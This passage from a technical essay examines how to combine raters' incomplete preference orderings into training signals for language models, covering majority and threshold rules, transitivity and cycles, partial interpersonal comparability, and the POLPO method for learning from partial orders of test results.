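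*HPSv3* (2025), which trains a model to score generated images, had 9 to 19 raters for each pair in the main part of its dataset and used only pairs with a confidence level above 95%. If that level is the share of raters who agree, every rater had to agree, because even 18 out of 19 is below 95%.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) averages raters' scores, but it trains reward models only on pairs where at least three raters prefer the same answer. Three to five raters score each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The procedure drops the pair if any rater says that neither answer is valid. Otherwise, it keeps the three scores closest to one another, discards the pair if these differ by more than two points, and rounds their average to a whole number. If the kept scores favor different answers, they must all be 1 or −1, since any other scores with opposite signs would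 differ by more than two points. Their average then rounds to zero, and reward training excludes pairs scored zero.

However, the researchers may have dropped the scores of the raters who disagreed. If three raters score a pair 2 and two score it −2, dropping the −2 scores makes a split panel look unanimous. Wang and colleagues calculate agreement after this selection and report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues kept every rating in MultiPref and found 0.27. This kind of filter may be enough for a developer who wants clean labels, but it can't establish that a whole panel agreed.

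### Counting the raters who abstain

With incomplete orderings, "majority" can mean two things. Pini and colleagues define majority rule so that $a$ is above $b$ if more than half of all raters rank it higher, counting those who leave the pair unranked in the total. The common alternative ignores abstentions and requires only that more raters rank $a$ above $b$ than the reverse.

Of the twelve raters, five prefer the blunt reply, three prefer the other reply, and four abstain. The definition of Pini and colleagues counts abstentions against the blunt reply, so the vote is five to seven and the pair stays unranked. If we ignore abstentions, the blunt reply wins five to three.

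The same choice matters for the three raters who never contradict one another. Raters 1 and 2 rank $a$ above $b$, raters 1 and 3 rank $b$ above $c$, and only rater 1 ranks $a$ above $c$.

| Rule | $a$ and $b$ | $b$ and $c$ | $a$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters must agree | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| More than half of all raters | $a$ above | $b$ above | unranked |
| More than half of those who rank the pair | $a$ above | $b$ above | $a$ above |

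Majority rule with abstentions counted ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ but leaves $a$ and $c$ unranked relative to each other. The result has no cycle, but it isn't transitive, because transitivity would require $a$ to rank above $c$.

Ignoring abstentions gives the full chain, but rater 1 alone decides that $a$ is above $c$. The same would happen on a panel of a hundred if the other 99 members considered the pair and declined to rank it. A quorum of two votes would prevent this, but it would again leave $a$ and $c$ unranked.

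Ignoring a rater who considered two answers and left them unranked leaves the decision to raters with firmer views. However, when there is no data on how a rater compares the answers, counting that rater against a ranking treats missing data as disagreement.

When some raters haven't compared two answers, we can sometimes determine which one the majority prefers without asking them. Suppose a panel has 50 members, and the developer has asked 30 of them about $a$ and $b$. If 28 rank $a$ higher, they are a majority of the panel, whatever the other 20 think. If only 22 do, the other 20 could still change the result. Pini and colleagues similarly propose distinguishing options that win however the missing judgments turn out from those that win only if they turn out a certain way.

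Threshold rules also return no verdict both when a group is evenly split and when nobody in it has a ranking. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann, in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, explain why the difference matters. If every member of a group is indifferent between two films and a passer-by prefers one, the group may as well watch that one. If the members already disagree about the films, one more person's preference is a poor reason to choose. Their example concerns indifference, but the situation is similar when a developer adds a new rater. That rater's view should probably carry more weight on a pair that nobody else could rank than on a pair that divides the panel, and the developer needs to keep the counts to tell these cases apart.

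*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) sets no threshold and instead uses the share of raters who prefer each answer as the training target. It fits several reward models together so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. In principle, $m(m-1)/2+1$ reward functions are enough to match these shares exactly for every pair among $m$ answers, so three answers need at most four. But the method assumes that each rater has a complete ranking, so any gaps in a rater's ordering must be resolved before training.

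### Closing the gap by transitivity

One way to repair the second row of the table is to take the transitive closure of the rankings, which puts $x$ above $y$ whenever a chain of rankings leads from $x$ to $y$. For the three raters, this adds the missing ranking of $a$ above $c$ and gives the same order as ignoring abstentions.

Again, only rater 1 supports the added ranking. The imbalance can be much greater in a larger group. Suppose that out of 101 raters, 50 say only that $a$ is above $b$, another 50 say only that $b$ is above $c$, and one ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$. Each link has 51 supporters, so the closure puts $a$ above $c$, even though only one rater ranked them that way.

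With four answers, the closure can add a ranking that no rater holds. Suppose one rater ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$ and leaves $d$ unranked against all of them. Another ranks $b$ above $c$ above $d$ and leaves $a$ unranked against all of them. The third ranks only $a$ above $b$ and $c$ above $d$. Two of the three raters support each of the rankings $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $d$, so the closure ranks $a$ above $d$ even though all three raters left that pair unranked.

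Closing the chain also violates independence. In the original example, suppose rater 2 withdraws the judgment that $a$ is above $b$ and leaves all three answers unranked. Only rater 1 now supports $a$ over $b$, so the chain breaks and the group no longer ranks $a$ above $c$, even though no rater changed their mind about $a$ and $c$.

If the majorities form a cycle, the closure ranks every answer in it above every other, in both directions. This can bury even a unanimous preference. Suppose three raters give these rankings:

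- $d$ above $a$ above $b$ above $c$
- $c$ above $d$ above $a$ above $b$
- $b$ above $c$ above $d$ above $a$

Majorities put $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $d$, so the closure puts $a$ above $d$, even though all three raters rank $d$ above $a$. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann accept this consequence and treat all the options in a cycle as in conflict, because they hold that a series of inconsistent opinions casts doubt on every option in it. This is a serious drawback for a developer who has promised to respect unanimity.

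Using transitivity to fill a gap is more defensible when the developer is predicting one rater's missing answer, because a rater who ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ is committed to ranking $a$ above $c$. If two different raters made those comparisons, their answers don't commit either of them to ranking $a$ above $c$.

### A threshold high enough to rule out cycles

A high enough threshold prevents cycles on every profile, including profiles with gaps. With $m$ answers, a threshold of $(m-1)/m$ is enough.

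To see why, suppose the group's rankings contained a cycle of $k$ answers, where $k$ is at most $m$. More than $(m-1)/m$ of the raters support each link in it, so fewer than $1/m$ of them fail to support any given link. Adding up the failures over all $k$ links gives

$$\text{share of raters who fail to support some link} \;<\; k\cdot\frac{1}{m}\;\le\; 1$$

At least one rater therefore supports all of the links. That rater would have to rank the answers in a circle, which a transitive ordering doesn't allow.

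The bound is exact because $m$ raters can produce a cycle by each starting the same list at a different place. With four raters, the orderings are $abcd$, $bcda$, $cdab$ and $dabc$. Three of the four rank $a$ above $b$, three rank $b$ above $c$, three rank $c$ above $d$, and three rank $d$ above $a$. Any threshold below three quarters would therefore accept the whole cycle.

The required level of agreement rises with the number of answers. Out of 100 raters, at least 67 must agree if there are three answers, 76 if there are four, and 91 if there are ten. With 100 answers, all 100 raters must agree, because the guarantee requires unanimity whenever there are at least as many answers as raters. A language model can write thousands of answers to one question. With 1,000 answers, fewer than one rater in a thousand may disagree or abstain. Up to nine of 10,000 raters could do so, but no developer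 collects that many judgments for each question.

Even this doesn't guarantee transitivity. If more than a share $t$ of the raters rank $a$ above $b$, and more than $t$ rank $b$ above $c$, then more than $2t-1$ do both, which may be too few to rank $a$ above $c$. Suppose 98 out of 100 raters rank $a$ above $b$ above $c$, one says only that $a$ is above $b$, and one says only that $b$ is above $c$. Then 99 raters support each of those two rankings, but only 98 support $a$ over $c$. A rule that requires 99 supporters therefore leaves $a$ and $c$ unranked, just as majority rule does with the three raters. This can happen in any group of three or more, at any threshold short of unanimity.

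A missing link does less damage to training than a cycle. As long as there are no cycles, some complete ranking is consistent with every comparison the group has made, and a flexible enough reward model can reproduce it. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann cite a related result by Sen that there are no cycles exactly when every selection of options contains at least one that no other option in the selection beats. A developer can therefore tolerate losing the guarantee of transitivity and concentrate on preventing cycles.

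*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when the threshold is only a simple majority and preferences vary randomly in a suitable way, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof splits the answers into separate small groups, each with at least a fixed chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that none contains one shrinks towards zero. For instance, if three raters rank three answers at random, a cycle appears one time in eighteen. Sixty answers can be split into twenty separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 68%, and with a thousand answers it is practically 100%.

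Cycles should be rarer among real raters than in this calculation, which assumes random rankings, because real raters mostly agree that a fluent, correct answer is better than gibberish. Any cycles should tend to involve answers of similar quality. But the calculation still shows why a dataset with few answers per question provides little evidence about cycles among all the answers a model could write.

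Since the bound covers every possible profile, a developer may do better to use a lower threshold and check the actual data for cycles. Nasipuri and colleagues break cycles by dropping some majority rankings. They compare this with a more cautious method that keeps only unanimous preferences if any cycle appears. Under the cautious method, a cycle among three closely matched answers can remove every majority ranking that isn't unanimous. Their own method can always keep the unanimous preferences too, because those cannot form a cycle.

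An answer that beats every other by a majority also stays at the top, because nothing beats it and so none of its links can be part of a cycle. The repair does not preserve independence, since how raters judge a third answer can affect whether the majority ranking of two others survives. Nasipuri and colleagues also assume that each rater ranks every answer. If raters skipped some answers, the method would need a rule for whether abstentions count.

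### When majorities are transitive anyway

A developer could also hope that the raters' orderings have a structure for which majority rule works. Pini and colleagues prove two such results for their version of majority rule, which counts abstentions against a ranking. On the profiles described below, the rule always returns a transitive ordering, satisfies unanimity and independence, and has no weak dictator.

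**Generalised value restriction** extends a condition that Sen introduced for complete rankings. Sen's condition holds if every set of three answers includes one that no rater ranks first among the three, one that no rater ranks second, or one that no rater ranks last. The generalised version allows raters to leave some answers uncompared. It requires Sen's condition to hold whichever linear extension we choose for each rater, where a linear extension is a complete ranking that keeps every comparison the rater made.

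For example, suppose five raters compare three replies that differ only in length. Two rank short above medium above long, one ranks long above medium above short, and two put medium above the others but can't rank short against long. Medium is never last, however we fill in those two missing rankings. Four of the five raters rank medium above long, and three rank it above short. Short against long gets two votes to one, with two abstentions, so that pair stays unranked. The result is a transitive ordering with one gap.

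To prove this by contradiction, suppose majorities put $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, but no majority puts $a$ above $c$. Any two majorities overlap, so some rater ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$. More raters rank $a$ above $b$ than rank $a$ above $c$, so some rater who ranks $a$ above $b$ doesn't rank $a$ above $c$. We can extend that rater's ordering to $c$ above $a$ above $b$. By the same reasoning, we can extend the ordering of some rater who ranks $b$ above $c$ to $b$ above $c$ above $a$. Across these three rankings, each answer appears once in each place, which the condition forbids.

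The three raters in the running example fail in this way. Rater 1 ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$. Rater 2, who says only that $a$ is above $b$, could fill the gaps as $c$ above $a$ above $b$. Rater 3 could fill them as $b$ above $c$ above $a$. These three orderings form the Condorcet cycle, so the raters violate the condition even though their stated rankings never contradict one another.

**Non-chaining profiles** avoid the problem by keeping each rater's ordering sparse, so that no rater ranks three answers in a row. Among any three answers, a rater may leave all of them unranked, rank only one pair, or rank one answer above the other two without ranking those two against each other. The third option may be reversed, with one answer below the other two, if it is reversed for all raters.

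Majority rule then never produces a chain, so it can't violate transitivity. If majorities put $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, the two majorities would share a rater, and that rater would rank three answers in a row, which the condition rules out. This argument also works if some raters single out a best answer and others a worst one, although the definition by Pini and colleagues doesn't allow that mixture. The running example doesn't meet this condition either, because rater 1 ranks $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a row.

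Some real datasets have the non-chaining shape. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which raters in five countries picked their favourite of four answers. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten raters judged the same four answers. Each label ranks one answer above the other three but doesn't rank those three against each other. If six out of ten raters pick the same answer, majority rule ranks it above the other three and leaves those unranked. If the picks split four, three, two and one, majority rule ranks nothing. Ignoring abstentions would instead order the answers by their number of picks. This order is always transitive, but an answer can come first with 40% of the picks.

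The guarantee in this case comes from the interface. Raters may well have had preferences among the three answers they didn't pick, but the interface doesn't record them, so the raters' full orderings could still produce majority cycles. A dataset with only two answers per question passes both tests trivially, since it contains no set of three answers to check.

Non-chaining is implausible as a description of what raters think, because anyone who can tell a good answer from a mediocre one, and a mediocre one from nonsense, ranks three answers in a row. Generalised value restriction is more believable when answers differ along a single dimension. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement in their two datasets. But two answers usually differ in more than length, and even on length, some users may want either one line or a full tutorial and like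 a medium-length answer least.

The condition is also stricter than necessary for majority rule. Three raters who leave the same three answers unranked violate it, because we could fill their gaps to form a Condorcet cycle. But these raters add no votes, so they can't create a cycle themselves. Pini and colleagues recommend the result for groups with few gaps and similar orderings. Those groups' judgments were already the easiest to combine, so for most training data a developer will have to check the counted majorities for cycles and missing links instead of relying on either theorem.

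## Can rough comparisons of preference strength close the gaps?

Threshold rules treat a rater who barely prefers the blunt reply the same as one who thinks the warm reply could do harm. If we knew how much each rater cared, one person's mild objection wouldn't have to block something many others strongly want. But comparing how much different people care seems to require a common unit, which nobody has.

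In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) wrote that economists had considered only two positions, that different people's gains and losses are fully comparable or that they aren't comparable at all. Sen developed a range of positions in between, which he called partial comparability. In the published version of his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of Emperor Nero. We can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans combined lost, without putting an exact number on anyone's gain or loss.

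### Using a range of weights

Suppose each rater $i$ gives answer $x$ a score $u_i(x)$, and the difference between two scores measures how much better one answer is for that rater. Different raters' scores may be in different units, so each rater gets a weight $w_i$ that converts their points into a common unit. The developer doesn't have to know the right weights, only a set $W$ of admissible ones. The group then ranks $x$ above $y$ if

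$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big) > 0 \quad\text{for every } w \text{ in } W$$

Suppose two raters compare three answers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. If $x$ replaces $y$, rater 1 gains four points and rater 2 loses one. If $x$ replaces $z$, rater 1 gains two points and rater 2 loses one. Let $r$ be rater 1's weight divided by rater 2's, and suppose we know only that $r$ lies between 1/3 and 3.

The net gain from $y$ to $x$, in rater 2's points, is $4r-1$. Its lowest value is 1/3, at $r = 1/3$, so $x$ ranks above $y$. The net gain from $z$ to $x$ is $2r-1$, which ranges from −1/3 to 5, so $x$ and $z$ stay unranked. This is a gap rather than a tie, because they would stay unranked even if $x$ were slightly better.

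| Admissible values of $r$ | $x$ and $y$ | $x$ and $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive number (no comparability) | unranked | unranked |
| 1/3 to 3 | $x$ above | unranked |
| 2/3 to 3/2 | $x$ above | $x$ above |
| Exactly 1 (full comparability) | $x$ above | $x$ above |

If the weights have no limit, one person's loss is enough to leave a pair unranked, which gives the intersection rule. If only one weighting is allowed, the rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, as classical utilitarianism does, and ranks every pair.

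In a larger group, suppose no rater's weight may be more than $k$ times another's. In the worst case for $x$, each rater who loses has $k$ times the weight of each rater who gains, so $x$ ranks above $y$ exactly when the total gain is more than $k$ times the total loss. If 99 raters gain one point each and one rater loses ten, $x$ wins with $k=3$ because 99 is more than 30, so a single objector still has some influence but no longer has a veto.

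When every gain and loss on a pair is the same size, this amounts to a threshold rule in which the share of raters who gain must exceed $k/(k+1)$, which is a half for $k=1$ and three quarters for $k=3$. Unlike threshold rules, this rule always returns a transitive ordering, because each weighting gives a transitive ranking and the group keeps only the comparisons on which all the weightings agree. In the Condorcet cycle, a rater who gains one point from $c$ to $b$ and one from $b$ to $a$ must gain two from $c$ to $a$. If all three raters space their answers this way and count equally, the three answers have equal totals.

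Like grades, scores help only if we can compare one rater's points with another's. Otherwise, as Sen points out, Arrow's theorem still applies. Multiplying all of rater 2's scores by ten leaves that rater's preferences unchanged, but it widens $y$'s lead over $x$ in those scores from one point to ten, so the unweighted sum now favours $y$. A rule that has to give the same result in any units can't use the sums, but limits on the weights make the sums usable again.

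### One rater with several scales

A rater with gaps in their ordering may have several sets of scores rather than one. Economists have studied this possibility since Robert Aumann's work in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published the standard theorem in 2004. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) builds on it.

The theorem concerns lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one answer and a 70% chance of another. Lotteries suit language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a rater's ordering of lotteries is transitive and doesn't jump when probabilities change slightly. Suppose also that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes how the rater ranks them. (Economists call this condition independence too, but it is separate from Arrow's.) Then there is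 a set $U$ of scoring functions such that the rater judges lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$ exactly when

$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad\text{for every } u \text{ in } U$$

The ordering is complete only if a single function is enough. Otherwise, the rater leaves a pair unranked when the functions disagree about it.

Rater 2 in the running example says only that $a$ is above $b$, so representing this rater's ordering takes two functions. One might give $a$, $b$ and $c$ the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the other 1, 0 and 1.5. Both put $a$ above $b$, but the first puts $c$ at the bottom and the second puts it at the top.

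Sen's idea also applies within one person. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) describes someone who finds fame and love only roughly comparable. This person prefers two units of either to one unit of the other, but can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love.

### Adding up raters who have gaps

Suppose a group and its members all have complete rankings of lotteries that meet the conditions above, and the group judges $p$ at least as good as $q$ whenever every member does. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's ranking must then come from a weighted sum of the members' scores, with no negative weights.

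Danan and colleagues extend this to raters and groups with gaps. The group now has a set of scoring functions too, and each of them has the form

$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0,\; u_i \in U_i$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that affects no ranking. So each of the group's functions takes one function from every rater's set and adds them up with some weights. If each rater's set comes from finitely many functions, there is a short proof, which Danan and colleagues sketch in a footnote. We treat every one of those functions as an artificial person with a complete ranking, and apply Harsanyi's original theorem to these people.

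The three raters who never contradict one another show what this can achieve. Suppose rater 1 scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ as 2, 1 and 0, and rater 2 has the two functions above. Rater 3, who says only that $b$ is above $c$, has one function with scores 2, 1 and 0 and another with scores 0, 1.5 and 0.5. The table shows each rater's lead for the first answer in each pair, and the lowest total lead when all three raters are weighted equally.

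| | $a$ over $b$ | $b$ over $c$ | $a$ over $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | −1.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 |
| Rater 3 | −1.5 to 1 | 1 | −0.5 to 2 |
| Lowest total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every total is positive no matter how we combine the functions, so the group ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$. The intersection rule ranked none of these pairs, and majority rule, with abstentions counted, did not rank $a$ against $c$.

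But this result depends on numbers I made up because raters 2 and 3 reported no strengths. If the gaps were wide enough to reach −3 instead of −1.5, the first two pairs would stay unranked. The result also depends on how uncertain the weights are. If one rater's weight may be up to 4/3 of another's, the full ranking only just holds. Between 4/3 and 2, only the ranking of $a$ over $c$ holds, and from 2 upwards no pair is ranked.

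The theorem also allows a developer to close gaps by imposing a choice. Danan and colleagues note that the group's ranking can be complete even if every rater's has gaps, because the group may use just one function from each rater's set. For a rater torn between candour and kindness, that means deciding between them on the rater's behalf. A further condition, which requires the group to treat different profiles consistently, rules this out and makes the group use every function in each rater's set. It is an open problem whether a weaker condition could allow some selection while keeping raters' weights separate from the choice of functions.

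McCarthy and colleagues add a condition which implies that if one rater leaves two answers unranked and all the others consider them tied, the group must also leave them unranked. The calculation in the table satisfies this condition, but a developer who chooses between the answers on the undecided rater's behalf violates it.

McCarthy and colleagues also allow infinite populations and drop the assumption that preferences don't jump. In their example, the person who values fame and love also values money, but only as a tiebreaker, so no amount of money makes up for less fame. Raters may similarly use tone only to choose between answers that are equally safe medically, and then no finite weight on tone is right. The group's representation is still a sum of the raters' representations, but each rater's may need a list or table of numbers instead of a single score. Benavoli and colleagues propose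 giving shutdown instructions this kind of strict priority, so that an AI system follows them however useful its unfinished task is.

None of these theorems supplies the raters' weights, so the limits on those weights have to come from another source. Harsanyi's theorem and its extensions don't assume that we can compare raters' scores, and halving a rater's scores while doubling that rater's weight gives the same group ranking.

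### Can labels show how strongly raters feel?

The scale of a reward fitted to one rater's choices reflects how consistently the rater chooses, which may differ from how much they care. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a rater picks $x$ over $y$ 95% of the time, the fitted score for $x$ is about three points higher than the score for $y$. If another rater picks $x$ 73% of the time, the difference is about one point. But the first rater may be very sure of a trivial preference, while the second may care a great deal but feel torn, or may just be tired. If we add up their fitted scores, the first rater has about three times as much influence on the pair.

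The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth defended a similar rule on principle, proposing that the smallest improvement a person can notice should count equally for everyone. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* calls this "one person one vote" and contrasts it with competitive markets, where the weights follow "one dollar one vote". Both rules determine how much each person's gains count, and fitting a model to choices doesn't justify either.

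Even if we accept the fitted unit, labels pooled without recording who gave them can't determine which answer has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this for raters divided into types, each with its own reward function.

Two populations can produce nearly the same share of labels for $x$ but differ on whether $x$ or $y$ is better on average. For example, everyone in one population might give $x$ a lead of 0.2 points, while in another, three quarters of raters give $x$ a lead of one point and the rest give $y$ a lead of six. About 55% of labels favour $x$ in both populations, but the average lead for $x$ is 0.2 in the first and −0.75 in the second.

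Two labels per rater help here, as they do in telling indifferent raters from divided ones. If each rater's errors are independent, both labels would favour $x$ for about 30% of raters in the first population and 40% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to estimate how much rewards vary between raters, and correct the training objective accordingly. Raters don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of labels from the same person can estimate what would happen if they did. The correction is approximate, but it requires only an anonymous identifier for each rater.

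Suppose instead that one rater of each type labels every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be the lead that type $u$ gives $x$ over $y$. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } x)}{P(\text{all choose } y)}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

So if we keep only the pairs on which all the labels agree, we can work out the sum of everyone's leads from the odds, and therefore the average. This is a surprising justification for filtering by unanimity, but the filter wastes data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward has to discard every pair on which the labels disagree. Direct methods train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

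The researchers tested the filter with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary training. For the directly trained language model, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the simulated raters had no gaps in their preferences, and the researchers kept drawing new labels from them until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people.

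### When the unit itself is uncertain

One of the examples in the paper has two equally common types and three answers:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The average favours $y_2$. Direct preference optimization, the most widely used direct method, ranks answers by Borda score, as ordinary reward training does. Its top answer changes from $y_2$ to $y_1$ when the share of $y_3$ among the sampled answers rises from 2% to 4%. If the developer samples all three answers equally often, the method ranks $y_1$ first, but it ranks $y_2$ first if everyone's choices become noisier.

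Unanimous labels would resolve the comparison in favour of $y_2$, by odds of $e$ to 1. But two raters, one of each type, would agree on whether $y_1$ or $y_2$ is better less than 1% of the time, and only when one of them picked the answer they like less. The result would depend entirely on these rare mistakes and on the logistic curve predicting their frequency correctly.

The average also assumes that a point means the same for both types, because the same curve turns everyone's leads into choices. If type B simply chooses more consistently than type A, its fitted scores are too large by an unknown factor. That factor acts as an unknown weight, so Sen's method applies. If the correct ratio between the two types' weights lies between 2/3 and 3/2, the method ranks $y_1$ and $y_2$ above $y_3$ but leaves the order of $y_1$ and $y_2$ undecided. Ordinary training ranks those two differently depending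 on the sampling and the noise.

Developers can also ask raters directly how strong their preferences are. HelpSteer3 does this with scores from −3 to 3, but one rater's 3 may mean the same as another's 1. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) instead uses statements without numbers, such as "I prefer $a$ to $b$ more than $c$ to $d$", and combines them with a scoring method that generalises Borda's rule. Raters may find these comparisons easier than giving numbers, but the method returns a complete ranking, so the group's ordering can't have gaps.

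### Helping whoever fares worst

A developer may not want to add up gains at all, because the total can be large even when one group fares badly. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, estimates a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group fares worst. In the two-type example, this rule picks $y_3$, which gives both types 4, whereas $y_1$ gives type B only 3 and $y_2$ gives type A only 1.

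Rules of this kind compare levels instead of differences, so we would only need to know who is worse off, not by how much. Sen notes that such comparisons can be enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

But comparisons between answers don't determine the overall level of each type's scores. If we add two points to all of type B's scores, every predicted label stays the same, but the rule now picks $y_1$. If we instead add ten points to all of type A's scores, it picks $y_2$. So any of the three answers can win, depending on constants that the labels can't determine. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if the group's ranking has to be the same for every set of rewards that fits the labels, the rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

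A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs a zero point from outside the comparisons. The developer could measure each group's reward relative to the starting model's average answer, but would then be helping the group that has gained least, which may not be the worst off. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did, could give a more meaningful zero if raters mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". The developer can instead keep a weighted sum and give disadvantaged groups more weight, which Shirali and colleagues accept as a legitimate choice for policymakers.

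### Who chooses the range?

The main objection to partial comparability is that choosing the admissible weights is itself a value judgment. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recounts that the economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of different people's well-being were "purely normative" and had no "scientific content". In the first example, $x$ ranks above $y$ if the weight ratio can't fall below 1/3, but the pair is unranked if the ratio can fall to 1/5. The developer can't determine from the labels which limit is right.

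I think this objection is correct, but it is stronger against a single set of weights than against a range. People may disagree about the right ratio, but if they all put it between 1/3 and 3, they all have to accept that $x$ is above $y$. They may still disagree about $x$ and $z$, and the rule leaves that pair open. A single ratio would settle that pair too, in favor of some of these people and against others. Refusing to choose weights doesn't avoid the judgment, since pooled training already gives more influence to raters who supply more labels or choose more consistently.

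Deciding whose opinions should set the limits is harder. Sen observes that if comparisons between people are matters of opinion, combining those opinions looks like another social choice problem. Suppose the developer admits every weighting that at least one rater considers reasonable. A rater who insists on counting a thousand times as much as anyone else can then widen the range until the rule is close to the intersection rule, which restores the veto. To prevent this, someone has to exclude extreme opinions about the weights.

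Developers can at least show how this decision affects the rankings by publishing the ratio of rater weights at which each ranking fails. In the first example, $x$ stays above $y$ as long as rater 1 has more than a quarter of rater 2's weight, and above $z$ as long as rater 1 has more than half. Anyone who disagrees with the developer's limits can then check which rankings would hold under their own.

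Sen is optimistic that rough comparisons will often be enough, and Pivato lists public decisions for which they are, such as quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. In these cases one side has far more at stake than the other, whereas two competent chatbot answers often differ only slightly for everyone. Suppose two raters disagree about a pair, and one's gain and the other's loss are each equally likely to take any value between zero and the same maximum. A limit of $k$ on the weight ratio then ranks a share $1/k$ of such pairs, or half of them for $k=2$. A large panel can rank a much larger share if most of its members prefer the same answer. But if it splits into two equal camps with equally strong preferences, the pair stays unranked however tight the limit is.

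## How can an incomplete ordering train a model, and what happens where it is silent?

Even with limits on the raters' weights, two equal camps with opposing, equally strong preferences leave a pair unranked. A developer who accepts such gaps needs a training method that can use an ordering without completing it first. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, called Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). It is designed for tasks such as programming, where software rather than people judges the answers.

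### Learning from passed and failed tests

A programming task usually comes with several tests, and each one gives a program a pass or a fail. One program dominates another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. This is the general form of the intersection rule, with tests in the place of raters. The paper's example has three programs and three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
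|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | pass | pass | fail |
| $y_2$ | fail | fail | pass |
| $y_3$ | pass | fail | fail |

Program $y_1$ dominates $y_3$. Program $y_2$ passes the one test that the others fail and fails the tests they pass, so it is not ranked against either.

The usual rewards distort this ordering. A reward for passing every test gives all three programs zero, so the model can't learn that $y_1$ is better than $y_3$. A reward for the share of tests passed ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ and ties $y_2$ with $y_3$, although the tests don't justify either comparison. Recording both unranked pairs as ties would be worse, because $y_1$ and $y_3$ would then have to be tied too.

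POLPO doesn't train a separate reward model. Like direct preference optimization, it computes an answer's score from the language model's own probabilities:

$$s(y)=k\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $k$ is a positive constant. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely.

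The next step turns scores into probabilities of whole rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry beyond pairs. It fills first place by drawing an answer with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, then fills second place in the same way from the answers that remain, and so on. The ranking $y_1, y_2, y_3$ therefore has probability

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}$$

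POLPO adds up the probabilities of all the linear extensions, the complete rankings that respect every comparison in the ordering. Its loss is minus the logarithm of that total. In the example, three of the six possible rankings put $y_1$ above $y_3$:

- $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$
- $y_1$, $y_3$, $y_2$
- $y_2$, $y_1$, $y_3$

Their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

The score of $y_2$ cancels out, leaving the Bradley–Terry probability that $y_1$ beats $y_3$. The loss therefore pushes those two scores apart and puts no pressure on the score of $y_2$.

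POLPO uses the probability that all the comparisons hold together, whereas training on one pair at a time treats each comparison separately. Suppose $y_1$ dominated both of the others and all three scores were equal. Both comparisons hold whenever $y_1$ comes first, which has probability 1/3. Treating them as independent would give $1/2 \times 1/2$, or 1/4, which ignores that both depend on how well $y_1$ does. The number of rankings grows quickly, with up to 40,320 for eight answers, but a recursive calculation avoids listing them. This calculation added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments.

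Two programs that pass the same tests also add no comparison, so POLPO treats ties and incomparable pairs alike. However, it doesn't count a missing test result as a failure.

### How well it works

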